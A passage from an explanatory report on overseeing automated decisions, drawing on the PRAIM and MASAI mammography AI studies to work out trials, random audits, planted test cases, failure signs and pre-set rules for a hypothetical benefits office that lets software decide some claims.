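The German PRAIM study, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomized. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

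Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This gave the comparison group a disproportionate number of suspicious examinations. The researchers learned about the habit while still collecting data and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that, based on the software's tag and the pair of radiologists, were about equally likely to end up in either group.

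| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 17.6 per cent more cancers (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They had 16 per cent more recalls before adjustment and slightly fewer after it. This change could be correct, because the raw groups differed in both their radiologists and their images. But the result depends on whether the researchers adjusted for everything that mattered, including anything else a radiologist noticed before picking a viewer. To check for bias, they tested a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8 per cent. The interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6, however, so a fair-sized bias is still possible.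 Random assignment in MASAI makes such a bias unlikely without relying on a statistical model.

PRAIM also does not establish how many cancers appeared between screenings, which the researchers planned to study after two to three years. They estimate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 57 per cent less to read and the AI group would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than the comparison group. The missing data matter most for this estimate, which subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the AI group's tagged examinations but can't account for any that both they and the software missed. The team included staff of Vara, which sells the software.

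Still, two quite different studies both found more cancers with AI, which makes it less likely that the Swedish result was a local accident.

### What screening has and other offices lack

Breast screening programmes can usually find out whether a decision was right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry records most of the dangerous cases that screening missed. A biopsy result also depends much less on who is on duty than a ruling on what "living together" means. The benefits office has no registry of wrongly refused tenants, and its rules change during testing. It has to establish the right answers itself, for example by having two senior staff decide a sample of claims without knowing who or what decided them before.

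This makes some trials easy to run and others impractical. Suppose the office wants to confirm that reviewers do better than the system in band C. It randomly gives 130 claims to the system and 130 to reviewers, and the senior staff then establish the right answers. If the true error rates are 20 per cent for the system and 8 per cent for reviewers, the trial has about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At 24 minutes a claim, the senior staff need 6,240 minutes, about two and a half days of the office's attention budget. They can correct any errors before the letters go out, so the only harm to tenants is a possible delay of a few days.

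Comparing two sensible referral rules is much harder. In the earlier calculation, referring the most uncertain claims first led to 105 errors a day, and referring by gain led to 98. To detect that difference in a trial of all claims, the office would need more than 60,000 claims under each rule. It could restrict the trial to the 200 of the day's 2,000 claims that the rules treat differently, but it would still need about 2,450 under each rule. The office would do better to measure the error rates in each band and use them to calculate which rule leads to fewer errors.

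### Auditing what the system decides alone

Once the division is in use, the office will learn about errors mainly in the claims that people open. To learn about errors in the rest, it has to have people audit a random sample of the decisions the system has already made. A computer should draw the sample, because staff would tend to pick claims that look odd, and the error rate in those is a poor estimate of the rate in the others.

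Suppose the office audits 10 band A claims a day for 30 days and finds 3 errors in 300. The estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent by the Clopper–Pearson method, which the MASAI trial also used. With 1,200 band A claims a day, that is between about 2 and 35 errors a day. The range is wide, but even its upper end is just below the reviewers' error rate of 3 per cent, so the audit supports leaving band A with the system.

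Auditors' own mistakes can distort the measured error rate. If one reviewer checks 300 claims and gets 3 per cent wrong, she will make about 9 errors, while the system makes about 3. The two will disagree on about 12 claims, and without a second opinion the office would blame the system for all of them and report an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A senior colleague should therefore decide every disagreement, which would take about 144 minutes a month at twelve minutes each. Errors that the system and the reviewer both make will still go unnoticed.

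The audit uses 10 of the 200 daily reviews. In band C those ten would avoid 1.2 errors a day, or 36 over the 30 days, while the audit finds only 3, so the reason to run it is the information it provides. If the error rate in band A rose to 5 per cent, the system would make 48 more errors every day, and learning of this even one day sooner would justify the month's audit. If reviewers already do two practice claims a day to keep up their skills, the office can also avoid most of the extra reviewing by drawing those 16 claims at random from band A and checking the reviewers' answers against the system's.

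### Where to look hardest

The system also settles claims in bands B and D, and the office may want to know how many errors the system makes in total. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey statistics, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For an error rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With 1,200 claims in band A, 500 in B and 100 in D, ten daily audits should go about four to A, four to B and two to D. Sampling in proportion to size alone would put nearly seven in A, where most audits find no errors.

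The rule requires error rates that the office is only beginning to learn. Ye and colleagues propose estimating them during the checking. Their program compares each human answer with the AI's prediction for the same item and estimates how much the differences vary within each task. It then assigns the next check to the task where that check would reduce the overall error most for its cost. It also treats tasks with few checks as possibly more variable than they look, so it doesn't abandon a task because the first few answers happened to agree.

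In simulated data, the method was as accurate as equal sampling with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers. In a real survey with 68 questions, where a language model predicted people's answers, it needed at most 4.5 per cent fewer. The gain was larger in scenarios the researchers designed so that tasks differed more in importance, cost and difficulty. An office with three bands would probably do almost as well by dividing the audits by hand.

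The method estimates averages and assumes that each task stays the same while the program collects data on it. A band that has looked safe for a year will get few checks, so the program will be slow to detect a change in that band. The office should keep a minimum number of audits in every band, whatever the program recommends.

### Test cases with known answers

Audits measure the system, but the office can also test its reviewers by planting files that look like ordinary referrals and have a known right answer. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells the screener whether she caught them. Real weapons are so rare that airports could hardly ever tell from ordinary records whether a screener was paying attention. The baggage-screening study described earlier used simulated threats for the same reason, and the planted cancers and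 the dangerous command also exposed misses that nobody would otherwise have counted.

The benefits office could give each reviewer one test claim a day. Eight reviews a day would go to test claims instead of band C, adding about one error a day. After 30 days, the reviewers would have decided 240 test claims. If they got 24 wrong, the office could put their error rate between about 6.5 and 14.5 per cent. But a single reviewer who got 3 of her 30 wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. A month of test claims is therefore a fair check on the group but a poor basis for judging individual reviewers.

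Some of the test files should contain a correct proposal, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The errors in the other files should come from real past mistakes. Designers who invent errors tend to choose ones that are easy to describe, such as a wrong date, and forget omissions, such as a missing letter from an employer. Managers should tell staff that test files exist, but not which files they are, and make sure that none can trigger a payment.

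### Signs of failure

Audits and test cases take weeks to produce clear results. The office's everyday records change faster, but each change has more than one possible explanation.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Possible failure | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high approval rates | The system is nearly always right | Reviewers approve without reading | Compare with the audited error rate, and plant test cases |
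| Falling review time | Better case notes or more practice | Skimming, fatigue or pressure to clear a backlog | Check accuracy on the same type of claim before and after |
| Growing queues | A short seasonal peak | Too many referrals, slower reviews or too few staff | Look at arrivals, minutes per review and staffing separately |
| More reversals on appeal | An advice charity is bringing stronger cases | Worse decisions, or a rule the office misreads | Read the reversed cases and audit refusals that nobody appealed |
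| Changed case mix | More claims of a familiar kind | Claims unlike those the system learned from | Compare error rates within each band, and check new types by hand |

Approval rates are the easiest to test. If audits show that the system is wrong on 20 per cent of band C claims, and reviewers reject only 3 per cent of its proposals in that band, the reviewers must be approving wrong decisions in at least 17 claims out of 100.

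Review time is harder to interpret. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag. They may have been saving their attention for the images that needed it or trusting the tag too much, and the times alone don't show which.

A change in case mix can make a system look worse even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose 100 claims a day moved from band A to band C, perhaps because a large employer cut its staff's hours. If the system decided them all, it would make 19 more errors a day, even with the same error rate in each band as before. The right response would be to reconsider which claims to refer, since the software would need no repair.

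New software can change the scores even when the cases stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the AI system that MASAI used. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. That is an improvement, but keeping a threshold set for the old version may change the number of cases referred.

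### Rules for changing the system's share

The office should decide in advance what results will make it widen or narrow the system's share, because a manager who has promised savings can nearly always find a reason to delay acting on a bad result. Lång and colleagues report that the MASAI researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could halt the trial if the detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate in the AI group was 6.1. They also monitored recalls throughout, because a fall below the earlier rate of 2.1 per cent could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

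The benefits office might adopt these rules.

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One grave error of a kind that could recur | Stops automatic decisions of that kind the same day |
| 7 or more errors in 300 audited band A claims | Restores the last software version that passed, and investigates |
| An update to the software or a change in the law | Replays past claims and runs silently before using the new version, and refers claims that the new law affects |
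| More than 40 claims waiting at closing time, three days in a row | Refers fewer claims, and does not shorten reviews |
| At most 14 errors in 300 band C claims in a silent run | Lets the system decide a tenth of band C, under audit |

With a true error rate of 1 per cent, an audit of 300 claims would find seven or more errors only about 3 per cent of the time. With a true rate of 3 per cent, it would find that many about four times in five. If the office applies the rule every month, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm a year, so its first response should be easy to undo. Checking the running total every day would cause more false alarms.

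Sending doubtful claims to people is often the wrong way to narrow the system's share. Each band A claim sent to a reviewer displaces a band C claim, where her review would have lowered the chance of error by 12 percentage points. Since she gets 3 per cent of band A claims wrong, the exchange reduces errors only if the system gets more than 15 per cent of the transferred claims wrong. If the system's error rate in band A has risen from 1 to 5 per cent, the office should repair the software or go back to the old version. If the errors are concentrated in one group, such as tenants paid in tips, the error rate for that group may well exceed 15 per cent, and its claims should go to reviewers.

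The limit of 14 errors for widening is based on the reviewers' error rate of 8 per cent. If the system gets 14 of 300 band C claims wrong, the upper end of the confidence interval is 7.7 per cent, and with 15 errors it would be slightly over 8. If the system passes, the office can still start with just 20 of the 200 claims a day and audit them for a month, while reviewers spend the four hours this frees on band D.
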